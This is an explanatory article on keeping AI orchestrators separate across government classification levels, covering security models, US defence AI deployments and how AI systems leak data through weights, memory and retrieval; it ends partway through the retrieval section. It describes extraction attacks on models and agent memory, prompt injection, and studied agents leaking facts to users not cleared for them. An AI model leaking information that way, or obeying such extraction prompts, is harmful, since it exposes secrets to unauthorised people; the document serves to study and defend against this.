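# Keeping AI orchestrators apart across classification levels: separate instances, sanitised summaries and manual release

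## What are classification levels, and how are their networks kept apart?

Governments classify information by how much harm its disclosure would do. They keep information at different classification levels on separate computer networks, and now run AI systems on several of them. An *AI orchestrator* is an AI system that plans a task, divides it among models, agents and tools, and combines their results. (An agent is an AI program that takes actions, such as searching a database or sending a message.) An orchestrator generally works better the more it can read, but classification limits what any one reader may see. One way to handle this conflict is to give each network its own orchestrator, let only rewritten summaries pass from a more secret network to a less secret one, and have a person approve each summary before release. Such an arrangement must satisfy rules that were in place long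 before these AI systems.

### Levels, clearances and need-to-know

For the United States, President Barack Obama (2009), in *Executive Order 13526*, set three levels. An official may mark information Confidential if its disclosure would foreseeably damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". The official has to be able to identify or describe the damage and, in significant doubt between two levels, must choose the lower. The order still defines the levels, as ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* confirmed in 2026. (ISOO, the Information Security Oversight Office, supervises classification across the US government.)

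Britain and Australia use similar words with different boundaries.

| Rank | United States | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Top Secret | Top Secret | Top Secret |
| Next | Secret | Secret | Secret |
| Lowest classified level | Confidential | Official | Protected |
| Outside the classified levels | Unclassified | (none) | Official: Sensitive; Official; Unofficial |

The rows show only rank. In the UK Government's *Government Security Classifications Policy Quick Read*, Official covers most of what the public sector produces, much of which US officials would leave unclassified. The British definitions of Secret and Top Secret also cover the network, and both require "dedicated physical infrastructure". The Australian column follows the Australian Government Style Manual's *Security classifications and protective markings*, which puts Official: Sensitive outside the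 security classifications. But the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, counts it as classified data in *Cyber security terminology* (2026).

A *clearance* is a government's finding, after vetting, that a person may see information up to a given level. In Australia, a Baseline clearance allows access up to Protected, Negative Vetting 1 up to Secret and Negative Vetting 2 up to Top Secret, according to *Security clearance definitions* by AGSVA, the country's main vetting agency. The highest clearance, which also allows access to some material under extra restrictions, used to be Positive Vetting. Joseph's *Changes to top secret security clearances* reported its replacement by Top Secret-Privileged Access.

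A clearance alone does not entitle someone to see classified information. Under Obama's order a person needs a favourable finding of eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a *need-to-know*, and the US Department of Defense still teaches these three conditions in its 2026 training. Need-to-know is a decision that a particular person requires particular information for an authorised government task. An analyst with a Top Secret clearance who works on one region has no right to browse the reporting on another. The UK Government balances this against a "need-to-share", because a report can't help protect anyone if nobody is allowed to read it.

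*Compartments* further restrict access to information within a level. The US order lets officials create "special access programs", open to few people, when the threat to particular information is exceptional and the normal criteria for its level would not protect it. Other markings restrict access by nationality. Australian Eyes Only data, for example, may not go to any foreign national, whatever that person's clearance. Two people with Top Secret clearances can therefore each have files the other may not open.

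### An evacuation by sea

Suppose a government has to evacuate several thousand of its citizens from a foreign port by ship. Consular officers, shipping agents and aid workers use an unclassified network, where an orchestrator keeps the passenger lists, matches families to ships and drafts messages telling people when to come to the quay. Military planners use a Secret network, where a second orchestrator schedules the naval escorts, picks routes and revises the sailing plan whenever a ship runs late. The last ship is currently due to leave on the 16th. Intelligence analysts use a Top Secret network, where a third orchestrator translates intercepted communications and compares them with other reporting. In one intercepted call, a militia commander tells a subordinate that the attack on the port will come on the 14th. The Secret planners need that date, or at least a deadline for clearing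 the port, and some idea of how reliable it is. They do not need to know whose call it was or how it was intercepted, and those details are the main reason the report is Top Secret.

### Security domains and air gaps

Each of the three networks is a *security domain*, meaning a system or group of systems under one security policy. Each level usually has one domain, but it can have several. The Australian Signals Directorate treats two organisations' Secret networks as separate domains. It does the same for two Secret networks within one organisation if one is for Australian eyes only and the other is open to named allies.

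When two domains connect, the more sensitive one is the *high side* and the less sensitive one is the *low side*. The terms are relative, so the planners' Secret network is the low side of its connection to the analysts and the high side of its connection to the consular staff. A *data spill* happens when information reaches a system or person not cleared to hold it. A spill can be accidental and need not involve an enemy. If the militia commander's name turns up in the planners' files, that is a spill even if every planner is loyal and nobody outside the building learns of it.

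The oldest way to prevent spills is an *air gap*, meaning physical separation with no permanent connection. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) describes the limits of this protection. People still have to patch and maintain an isolated network and want to move files on and off it, so they carry removable media across. Each transfer bridges the gap while it lasts, often with less filtering and record-keeping than a permanent, purpose-built connection would have. Attackers and malicious insiders have got into air-gapped networks this way in publicly known cases.

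### No reading up, no writing down

In the early 1970s David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, of the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, worked out for the US Air Force what a computer must enforce if it is to hold secrets of several levels. Their model has *subjects*, which are people and the programs that act for them, and *objects*, such as files. Every subject and object has a label made up of a level L and a set of compartments C. One label *dominates* another when its level is at least as high and its compartments include all of the other's:

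(L₁, C₁) dominates (L₂, C₂) when L₁ ≥ L₂ and C₁ ⊇ C₂.

Two rules follow.

- **No reading up.** A subject may read an object only if the subject's label dominates the object's.
- **No writing down.** A subject may write to an object only if the object's label dominates the subject's.

The ban on reading up stops a planner with Secret clearance from opening a Top Secret file. Bell and LaPadula also needed the ban on writing down because an honest analyst may run software with hidden instructions to copy whatever it reads into an unclassified folder. The software acts with the analyst's authority, so the ban on reading up does not stop it. The ban on writing down blocks the copying without anyone having to inspect the software.

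Together, the rules control every chain of transfers. If a subject reads file A and then writes to file B, the subject's label dominates A's and B's label dominates the subject's, so B's label dominates A's. The same holds at each further step. Information can therefore only stay at its current label or move to labels that dominate it. If neither of two labels dominates the other, as with two Top Secret files in different compartments, no information may pass between them.

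A few years later Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, built a model for *integrity*, which concerns whether data is trustworthy rather than whether it is secret. Biba gave subjects and objects integrity levels and reversed the secrecy rules. Subjects cannot read down, so a trusted subject does not take in untrustworthy data, and they cannot write up, so an untrusted subject cannot corrupt trustworthy data. Integrity and secrecy are different properties (a public tide table is not secret but needs to be accurate), but on government networks they tend to rise together because fewer and better-vetted people have access to the high side.

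The two models disagree about almost any transfer between levels. For example, the Secret planners want the port's berth timetable from the unclassified network. Bell–LaPadula allows this transfer because no planner learns anything above their clearance. Under Biba, the timetable is suspect because outsiders can reach the network it comes from. One of them may have altered a berth number, or planted a sentence that the Secret orchestrator will obey as an instruction, which is known as *prompt injection*. Bell–LaPadula forbids sending the date of the military attack from Top Secret to Secret, but Biba allows it because the planners would be reading from a better-protected source.

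If an organisation applied both models strictly, with one ranking for secrecy and integrity, a subject could read and write only at its own level and the three networks could exchange nothing. Real systems relax the rules and guard the exceptions. The Australian Signals Directorate lists threats in both directions: hostile content going up, which endangers the high side's integrity and availability, and data spilling down, which endangers its confidentiality. It also lists a combined attack, in which an attacker sends malicious software up to leak data back down the return path. A network is open to this attack if it is careful about only its imports or only its exports.

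### Why a release downward needs someone's authority

Under a strict reading of Bell–LaPadula, the planners never learn the date and the last ships sail into the attack. Bell and LaPadula knew that no working organisation could run that way, so they allowed for *trusted subjects*, which may write down (pass information to a lower classification level) because someone has established that they will not misuse the power. The model does not specify how to judge whether a person or program meets that standard, so that judgement is made outside it.

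Classification law works the same way. Under Obama's order, anyone who paraphrases or restates classified information must carry its markings over to the new document, so a new sentence giving the content of the intercept is as secret as the intercept. Information can legitimately move to a lower level in two ways. An official with authority over it, such as the one who first classified it or that official's successor, can *downgrade* it, which means deciding that a lower level now gives enough protection. Or a writer can produce a *sanitised summary*, a text rewritten so that it no longer contains or reveals what made its source more highly classified. Someone must then judge whether the rewriting succeeded. A *release gate* is the point at which an authorised person must approve a transfer to a lower level.

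*Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (2025), from New Zealand's Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), allows data to leave a domain classified Confidential or above only if someone on a strictly limited list of designated people authorises it, and requires agencies to log every export. It also prohibits any gateway that would let data flow directly from a Top Secret network to one below Secret, or from a Secret network to an unclassified one. Under those rules, the evacuation would need another network between the planners and the consular staff, and several people would handle a warning meant for the passengers before it reached them.

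The rules for disclosure are looser in an emergency, but an official must still decide. Where there is an imminent threat to life, the US order lets an agency head, or someone the agency head designates, disclose classified information to people who are not otherwise eligible to receive it. That official must disclose as little as possible to as few people as possible and promptly report the disclosure to the originator. The information stays classified afterwards. An official could tell the captain of a chartered ferry about the 14th on those terms.

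### Separate networks, or one system with labels

The Australian Signals Directorate describes two ways to handle data at several classification levels. The standard one, Multiple Independent Levels of Security, gives each level its own network, and governments use it widely because it is simple and the separation is easy to achieve. The alternative is a *multi-level system*, which holds data of every level, gives each item a machine-readable label, and checks that label against the user's clearance at every access. An analyst could then search once for everything they are allowed to see, instead of searching each network in turn. However, every label has to be right for as long as the information exists, which the Directorate considers difficult and expensive to guarantee. Designers of AI orchestrators face the same choice, with the added difficulty that a model mixes what it reads.

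A *cross-domain solution* is an assured system that controls what passes between security domains and blocks everything its policy does not expressly permit. A *transfer* solution moves data from one domain to another. It may include a *guard*, which inspects content and allows or blocks it, and a *data diode*, hardware that lets data flow one way only. GCSB requires physically separate upward and downward paths, each with its own diode. An *access* solution lets a person with the right clearances work in several domains from a single device, without moving files between them.

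In the evacuation, a liaison officer cleared for Top Secret could use an access solution to see the intercept in one window and the sailing plan in another. If the officer then types "finish by the 13th" into the plan, information has moved down a level without passing through a transfer solution. The officer has acted as the trusted subject, and the release was proper only if someone had given the officer the authority to make it.

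### What an AI instance holds

An *instance* is one running copy of an AI system with its own weights, memory, search index, logs and credentials. The Australian Signals Directorate now lists AI agents among the "non-human users" that an organisation may authorise to access a system, which makes an orchestrator a subject in Bell and LaPadula's sense: it reads and it writes. The usual conditions for access fit it badly, though. A model cannot sign a nondisclosure agreement, and its need-to-know changes with every task. An instance is also a store of what it has read, in more places than a human reader would expect:

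- **Weights**, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. If engineers train the model further on classified documents, traces of those documents can remain in the weights.
- **Context**, the text in front of the model during the current task, including its instructions, the documents it has opened and the results its tools have returned.
- **Long-term memory**, the notes that the system saves in one session and reads in later ones.
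- **The search index**, a processed copy of a document collection from which the system retrieves relevant passages.
- **Caches**, which hold recent inputs or partial results so that the system need not compute them again.
- **Logs**, the record of requests, answers and tool use that administrators and auditors rely on.
- **Credentials**, the passwords and digital keys with which the instance opens other systems. They hold no reports themselves, but they determine which reports the instance can fetch.

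The three orchestrators in the evacuation could start as identical copies of one commercial model without leaking anything. They count as separate instances as long as each keeps its own copy of everything on the list once work begins. When the Top Secret orchestrator translates the call, the date of the attack enters its context and very likely its logs and caches. The ban on writing down makes each of those stores Top Secret, so any part of the Secret or unclassified orchestrator that draws on one of them is reading up.

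## How do governments run AI on classified networks today?

The best-documented case is the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War. By late 2026 it offered three commercial models to its whole workforce for unclassified work. It also ran commercial models on classified networks, but has published much less about which models, on which systems and for how many people.

### Impact levels

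The department grades cloud services by *impact level* (IL), which determines what data a service may hold. Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) explains that IL5 is the highest level for sensitive unclassified data. It covers controlled unclassified information (CUI), which agencies must protect even though it is not classified. IL6 covers Secret data. Above it is IL7, which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes as "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. In the evacuation, the passenger lists contain passport numbers, so they are CUI and would need IL5. The sailing plan would need IL6 and the intercept IL7.

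An impact level applies to the environment that hosts a model, not to the model itself. Google's Gemini could run at all three levels if engineers installed a separate copy at each. A planner who pasted the sailing plan into the IL5 copy would cause a data spill, even though an identical copy at IL6 would be allowed to process the same text.

### GenAI.mil, the unclassified platform

GenAI.mil, the department's portal for commercial AI at IL5, opened in December 2025 with Gemini. On 31 August 2026 the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that about 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal by September, and that around 500,000 of them used it almost every day. An official said that only about 80,000 people in the department were using generative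 AI when the second Trump administration began.

Approval takes time even for unclassified work. According to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), work on ChatGPT Mil, a version fit for controlled unclassified information (CUI), began in February. In June an OpenAI official expected it to go live in early July, but it arrived nearly two months later than expected.

The Department of War presents ChatGPT Mil as a tool for document-heavy work such as planning and logistics, with chat, files, projects and customised chatbots. Fortune (2026) reported that it keeps data within its own environment and that OpenAI does not train models on that data. This keeps the data out of the model's weights, but an instance also stores data elsewhere. Grok for Government has "persistent projects and reusable playbooks", which the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to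 War Department's AI System Options* presents as a way to capture institutional knowledge. Playbooks are useful for this because they keep users' input from one session to the next.

Gemini on GenAI.mil also connects to Google Search, which no isolated network could allow. The War Department advertised at the launch that Gemini would ground its answers in search results to make them more reliable.

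### The agreements for classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the War Department announced that eight companies would put their AI on its classified networks, at both IL6 and IL7. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, and gives the purpose as "lawful operational use". Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, distinguished model companies from infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, which can host other firms' models.

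Some of the companies with these agreements had contracts and others were still settling the details, Breaking Defense reported, and the department gave no dates for when models would be available. The agreements therefore did not mean that eight new systems were running. In late September James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, still spoke of deployment in the future tense, saying the department was "going to proliferate" frontier models (the most capable ones) to SIPR (its Secret network), JWICS (Top Secret) and special access programs.

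Anthropic's Claude was running on classified networks before the agreements, inside the Maven Smart System, a military data and targeting system from the software company Palantir. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out certain uses connected with mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department insisted that the contract allow "all lawful purposes", and when talks failed it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered its products off national security systems. Anthropic sued. In late August a federal district judge ruled against the designation, but a second case was still before an appeals court in September.

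Meanwhile, Michael told reporters that the department had moved about 90% of its work off Anthropic's models by 10 September, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). He expected to finish by the end of that month and said the Maven work had moved months earlier, to models that included ChatGPT and Grok. So at least two of the newer suppliers' models were in use on a classified system by then, even if the wider rollout had not happened.

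Michael also said that depending on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. The department now treats the model as a replaceable part. This matters for keeping classification levels apart because engineers can swap an instance's weights but leave its document collection, logs and credentials in place. The new model can then read any secrets they contain.

### What the supplier does inside the boundary

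A supplier may also keep a role after installation. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment in which the company runs its own safety software. This includes *classifiers*, smaller models that check whether the main model is being used for forbidden purposes, which OpenAI says it will update itself. Engineers with security clearances work alongside the government, and cleared safety researchers stay involved. The agreement excludes the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, which would need a new agreement.

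OpenAI wants this arrangement so that it can verify for itself how the government uses its models. But a classifier that reads Secret prompts handles Secret data, and so does an engineer who investigates its alerts. Both have to work inside the Secret domain, and any record of an alert that reveals what the user asked has to stay there too. OpenAI does not explain in its post how much its staff outside that domain can learn, or how classifier updates get in.

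### How a model reaches an isolated network

The chatbots most people use send each question over the internet to a model in the supplier's data centre. Users on a network with no outside connection cannot reach that model, so somebody has to install a copy on the network itself.

In May 2024, Microsoft gave US intelligence agencies a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that runs on a cloud isolated from the internet. The cloud is a shared data centre that users reach over a government network. Microsoft executives called it the first major language model to run fully separated from the internet, according to *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024). The work took 18 months, and in theory about 10,000 people could use the model.

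Accounts of that system, of a later one at Los Alamos and of Google's product for isolated sites show the usual steps:

1. The supplier prepares hardware that will stay inside the boundary. Google first surveys the customer's building for space, power, cooling and connectivity, and a manufacturer then ships complete racks of machines, as Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes. Microsoft overhauled an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa.
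2. Someone carries the software and weights in. Google's customers download the software on a connected machine and copy it to a portable drive. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which works on US nuclear weapons, had a more elaborate delivery. In a passage that van der Weij quotes, Keating (2026), in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, reports that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases. These held the weights of o3, a reasoning model.
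3. Staff verify the copy and load it. Google has customers compare a *checksum*, a short code computed from the file, which would almost certainly differ if the file had changed on the way. A match shows that the copy is faithful, but it cannot show that the original was safe.
4. Security officials test the system and accredit it for a given level. This need not come before installation. Microsoft's service was already answering questions when the intelligence agencies still had to accredit it.
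5. The model runs without an outside connection. It has the knowledge it gained in training and whatever the network's own documents contain, but it cannot look anything up on the web.
6. To update the model, staff repeat the import. The supplier cannot push a new version over the internet as it would to an ordinary customer.

The GPT-4 model in Microsoft's service was static, so it could read files but not learn from them. William Chappell, the Microsoft executive in charge, said this kept the model "clean", so that it would not absorb secrets from users' questions and later reveal them. The precaution is sensible and easy to verify, because the file containing the weights should not change. But it protects only the weights, not the instance's context, logs and other stores.

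Search needs its own installation too. Google Cloud's *Available Generative AI models* lists *embedding* models among those offered for isolated sites. These models turn text into lists of numbers so that a computer can find passages with similar meanings. The Top Secret analysts need one inside their network, because sending the intercept to an outside embedding service would be a spill.

All this makes separation expensive. Los Alamos ran o3 on Venado, a supercomputer used for open science in its first year. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) says it always planned to move Venado to a secure network for national security work. Keating reports that several research projects lost access when it moved. That was a large part of the reason for ordering two more supercomputers, one for weapons and one for less classified science. A government that wants an orchestrator at three levels should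 expect to buy, accredit and maintain three sets of hardware.

If each network receives updates on its own schedule, the planners could also be using a newer model than the analysts, and the two models might summarise the same report differently. Michael spoke of Maven users trying "newer versions" of ChatGPT, so updates do arrive, but the department has not said how often.

Other governments have bought similar equipment. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists three Singaporean agencies, including the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies, among the early users of Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud. Google sells both an isolated version and a connected one, so it is unclear from this list whether any of the three runs Gemini on a classified network.

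### The US rule on classified information and AI

In the United States, Notice 2026-01 (ISOO, 2026), issued on 30 March, prohibits agency personnel from entering classified information or CUI into an AI system that is internet-enabled, connects to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or connects to environments without the accreditation or protection such information requires. It also advises agencies to bring their technology, security and classification staff together before deciding what a system may hold.

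Read literally, the first of those conditions seems to forbid GenAI.mil's combination of CUI and a Gemini model that consults Google Search. The department has still accredited the platform for CUI, so it presumably thinks the accreditation satisfies the rule.

To help officials discuss particular products, ISOO describes three types of AI system:

- An *open* system keeps taking in new data and may change its behaviour in response, like a chatbot that learns from its users.
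- A *closed* system works within a fixed boundary and changes only when developers or administrators change it. ISOO's examples include a pre-trained model that gets no updates, or only planned ones.
- An *asymmetric* or one-way open system takes in outside information but does not pass on what users enter, beyond their session or a boundary that the administrator sets.

An orchestrator does not fit neatly into any of these types. Its weights may be fixed, as in a closed system, but it continually reads new reports and may save notes for later use. ISOO also associates closed systems with predictable output, while language models often answer the same question in different ways. The one-way type is closest to what Bell and LaPadula's rules require of the Top Secret orchestrator. However, ISOO attaches no separate requirements to the types, so calling a product "one-way" does not give it any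 additional permissions or require anyone to test the claim.

ISOO's notice contains no procedure for marking an AI system's output or moving it between accredited levels. The general rule that a paraphrase carries its source's markings still applies, but agencies must decide for themselves whether software may apply the markings, who checks them and what evidence a releasing official should see. ISOO also worded the prohibition in terms of what personnel enter, which suits a chat window better than an agent that uses its own credentials to fetch files nobody chose.

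The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the US defence department to set a department-wide policy on AI security, covering risks such as tampered training data and unauthorised access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Another section calls for testing standards for the use of publicly available models in classified environments. The department is also piloting AI in the classification process itself, as Lawrence (2026) reported in October in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*.

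### Agents and orchestrators

A chatbot that only answers questions can leak what a user shows it. An orchestrator can also leak information it retrieves itself, so the risk depends partly on how far the department has moved from chatbots to orchestrators.

The Department of War rapidly expanded its use of AI agents on unclassified networks in the spring of 2026. GenAI.mil gained Agent Designer, a Gemini tool for building agents without writing code. The department's *Launch of Agent Designer* says that these agents can carry out multi-step tasks, draw on various data sources and be passed between team members. By mid-April, less than five weeks after the tool appeared, users had built over 103,000 agents and run 1.1 million sessions, an official told Breaking Defense for *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). Another official, Jacob Glassman,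 said that users had built 100,000 agents in two weeks, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). In its May announcement, the department put the number of agents in the "hundreds of thousands".

People used the agents less than their number suggests. A session is one person using one agent once, and the platform logged 1.1 million sessions in the first five weeks after launch, or just under, which averages about 11 per agent and more than 220,000 a week. The official put current use lower, at about 180,000 sessions a week, or one for every seven of the platform's roughly 1.2 million users. Either the early enthusiasm had faded or the two figures cover different periods. Many of the popular agents did routine staff work, such as drafting a report on lessons learned for a person to review. These are closer to a chatbot with saved instructions than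 to an orchestrator that runs an evacuation.

In September an anonymous official told Vincent, "I can't build agents," adding that GenAI.mil had no API (an interface through which other software can use the model) and could not work inside an email inbox. Yet a photograph with the same article shows the GenAI.mil task force teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents in July. The most likely explanation is that the official and the task force mean different things by "agent". The official was comparing GenAI.mil with a commercial Claude subscription at home, and may not have counted a helper that stays inside the portal. The official may also have lacked access to the agent-building tool. Either way, an orchestrator needs connections to systems such as a scheduler or a message queue, and nobody can connect the model to them without an API. Harper reported later that month that the department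 was rethinking how to integrate agents, and that its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, worried about having enough computing power.

Evidence from classified networks is thinner. *From Frontier Models to Frontline Networks* (2026), a post by the government contractor S2i2, reports Stanley saying in May that the department processed 894 million tokens a day in "agentic workflows" during the US war with Iran in 2026. A token is a word or part of one. The figure is less striking than it sounds, because an agent rereads much of its context at every step and can use millions of tokens on one long task. The post also asserts, without giving evidence, that agents now run on SIPR and JWICS. It mentions Maven handling about 13,000 targets in the same campaign, so some of the wartime work was probably classified, but Stanley's figure as quoted is not broken down by network.

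Most of the internal design of these systems is not public. SIPR and JWICS probably have separate copies of any model they both use, since a model on one network cannot simply call a model on the other. Arrangements within a level are harder to infer. Two commands on SIPR might share a search index or have one each, and logs might be kept for a week or for years. The department's announcements also do not describe an orchestrator on one network preparing summaries for an orchestrator on another. The evacuation's three orchestrators therefore combine parts that governments are known to have, such as isolated models and cross-domain solutions, in an arrangement that no government has publicly said it uses.

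## How can an AI system carry information from one level to another?

Suppose the government in the evacuation runs one orchestrator for both the Top Secret analysts and the Secret planners. An analyst uses it to translate the intercepted call. An hour later a planner, who is not cleared for the intercept, asks the same orchestrator when the last ship should leave. The date of the attack could reach the planner through the orchestrator's model weights, long-term memory, search results, search index, caches or logs, or through a later model trained on its output.

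*Bleed* is a data spill that passes through something an AI system retains or shares. It can be accidental, as when the orchestrator finds the date in its notes and builds a schedule around it. It can also be deliberate, as when someone asks questions designed to extract the date from stored material. A safeguard that prevents nine in ten accidents is worth having, but someone who can keep trying will look for the cases it misses.

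Ordinary software can keep a file's label attached when it copies the file, but a language model has no equivalent. *Seven Security Challenges in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model mixes its inputs together internally, so a piece of data loses its label once the model has processed it. The paper bases this on how the models work and did not measure it. If it is right, the orchestrator cannot identify which parts of its own output came from the intercept.

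The published measurements of leakage come from laboratories and commercial services, so they show which paths exist but not how often a classified system leaks.

### Weights

Conversation normally leaves a model's weights unchanged, so the date gets into them only if engineers later train the model on the analysts' reports or on logs of their sessions. In training, software adjusts the weights so that each word of a passage becomes more probable given the words before it. If a report reads "the attack on the port will come on the 14th", training raises the probability of "14th" after the words that precede it. A model that can complete such a passage word for word has *memorised* it.

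Milad Nasr and colleagues showed that outsiders can extract memorised text from a commercial product. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), they asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. The model eventually stopped repeating the word and produced other text, some of it copied from its training data. They spent about $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages that exactly matched text from the internet.

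How much a model memorises depends on how its developers train it. *Hubble* (2025) compared eight models with 1 billion or 8 billion weights, trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Half of the models saw the same data as the others, but with test passages inserted. The models trained on more data memorised these passages less well, an effect the paper calls dilution. In further runs, models that saw the passages only early in training tended to forget them. Training an existing model on classified reports (*fine-tuning*) would probably create the opposite conditions, because the collection would be small and the model would see it last.

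In 2026, the US Department of War was considering letting AI companies train models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, citing MIT Technology Review, companies such as OpenAI and xAI would train military versions of their models inside accredited data centres. The department would still own the data, and company staff would see it only rarely and with clearances. Officials planned to test the idea first on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

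These safeguards cover the training, but the department would also have to decide who may use the finished model. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, propose a simple rule: give a fine-tuned model only to people who may open every document used in its fine-tuning. Nobody can then learn anything from the model that they could not have read anyway. In Bell and LaPadula's terms, if the training documents have labels (L₁, C₁), (L₂, C₂) and so on, the weights need the label

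(max(L₁, L₂, …), C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ …).

Training a model on a single Top Secret report makes its weights Top Secret. Training it on a report from each of 20 compartments would restrict it to people with access to all 20, which could leave it with very few users. The alternative is to let every analyst use it, but Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs a data company, told Fortune that if every analyst's assistant knows all of an agency's secrets, "compartmentalization goes out the window" (German, 2026, *These startups are racing to make AI safe*).

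Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft accept this drawback. Their method searches for groups of people and documents in which every person may open every document, then trains one model per group. Microsoft sells a version of it as Copilot Tuning. The researchers reject filters on the model's output because a filter can detect a credit card number but not whether an answer came from a report that the user may not see. The model may also paraphrase the report instead of quoting it.

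Another possible safeguard is *differential privacy*, a training method that adds random noise so that no single record has much effect on the model. In its standard form, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means more protection. For k related records, the limit is e^(kε). If 20 reports mention the 14th and ε is 1, the limit is e²⁰, or about 485 million. That is too high to guarantee any real protection, although the model may still not leak. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023), Nils Lukas and colleagues found that differential privacy reduced the personal details they could extract from fine-tuned models, but about 3% still came out.

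### Long-term memory

An orchestrator that runs an evacuation for two weeks needs to keep notes. After translating the call, it might save "assume the port is unsafe from the 14th" so that the analysts don't have to repeat themselves. If it uses the same notes when working for the planners, the date may appear in their next sailing plan.

In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of accident. They wrote 265 workplace scenarios, such as assigning shifts or discharging a hospital patient, and labelled each fact by whether the task required it and which users were allowed to see it. There was no attacker, and agents could complete every task without exposing anything. In one set of tests, each user had an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. When the agents had no long-term memory, between 14.9% and 28.0% of the facts hidden from a user reached that user's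 agent, depending on how firmly the instructions stressed privacy. When each agent had a private memory store and access to a shared one, the rate rose to between 35.6% and 50.0%.

These figures overstate the risk of a single session, because the researchers ran each scenario three times and counted a fact as exposed if it leaked in any run. The agents also had to decide what belonged in the common store, with no software to enforce the limits, but a shared orchestrator that relied on the model's discretion would work the same way.

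When a single agent served everyone, it passed on personal details unrelated to the task only 0.2% of the time, but it passed on private details attached to useful facts 35.7% of the time. The intercept resembles the second case, because the date the planners need is in the same sentence as the commander's name.

Adding a second program to check what the single agent passed on cut inappropriate disclosures from 24.8% to about 6%. But it also reduced the share of necessary facts that got through from 97% to between 75% and 78%. In the evacuation, such a program might remove the deadline along with the commander's name.

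A note can also affect the planners' work without appearing in it. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a reasonable instruction from one user changed an agent's answers to others. For example, one user says that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent saves this, and a later user who means the calendar year gets a wrong count of hospital patients. Across three datasets, between 57% and 71% of later answers changed. The researchers chose later tasks related to the saved instruction, so most real requests would be at less risk, and they measured wrong answers rather than disclosed secrets. Still, if the schedule suddenly ends on the 13th and nobody can explain why, the planners have learned something about the intercept.

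Yang and colleagues then had a model rewrite each exchange before saving it, to remove anything specific to one user. In a dataset of workplace messages, this reduced the share of changed answers from 57% to 6%. In one of the hospital datasets, where the saved records included program code, the share fell only from 71% to 33%. Rewriting notes before saving them to a shared memory is therefore much less reliable than keeping two separate memories.

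Deliberate extraction takes little skill. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) describes attacks on a medical agent and a shopping agent, each with 200 past requests in memory. Before acting, each agent retrieved the three or four stored requests most similar to the new one to use as examples. The researchers claimed to have lost the examples and asked for them back in a form the agent could produce. The shopping agent could only click and search, so they told it to type the examples into the search box. With 30 such prompts, they recovered 50 requests from the medical agent and 26 from the shopping agent. Both agents ran on GPT-4o, which is now old, and newer models may refuse more often. A request can itself be secret. For example, "compare this with other reports of an attack on the 14th" reveals the date of the attack.

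Deleting notes afterwards is unreliable. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of earlier studies, found that deletion and redaction did not always work consistently for different users of a shared memory. One reason is that an agent may have copied the date from the original note into a summary. Some secure systems avoid the problem by erasing questions and answers after every session, as German reports. That would suit an analyst who wants a single translation, but the evacuation's orchestrator would need to be given the sailing plan again every morning.

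### Retrieval

The orchestrator may search a document collection with its own credentials instead of the user's. If those credentials open the Top Secret library, a search to answer a planner's question about the port can return the intercept. The orchestrator may then summarise the intercept in its answer, even though the planner cannot open it.

Labels are supposed to stop an AI system from carrying information between levels, but they sometimes fail in commercial products. In January 2026 Microsoft found that its office assistant, Copilot Chat, was summarising emails marked confidential even where customers had set a policy to stop it. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that the bug affected the Sent and Drafts folders. These are in a user's own mailbox, so the bug did not let one person read another's mail. But it shows that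 a correctly labelled document can still get through if the software that checks labels has a bug.

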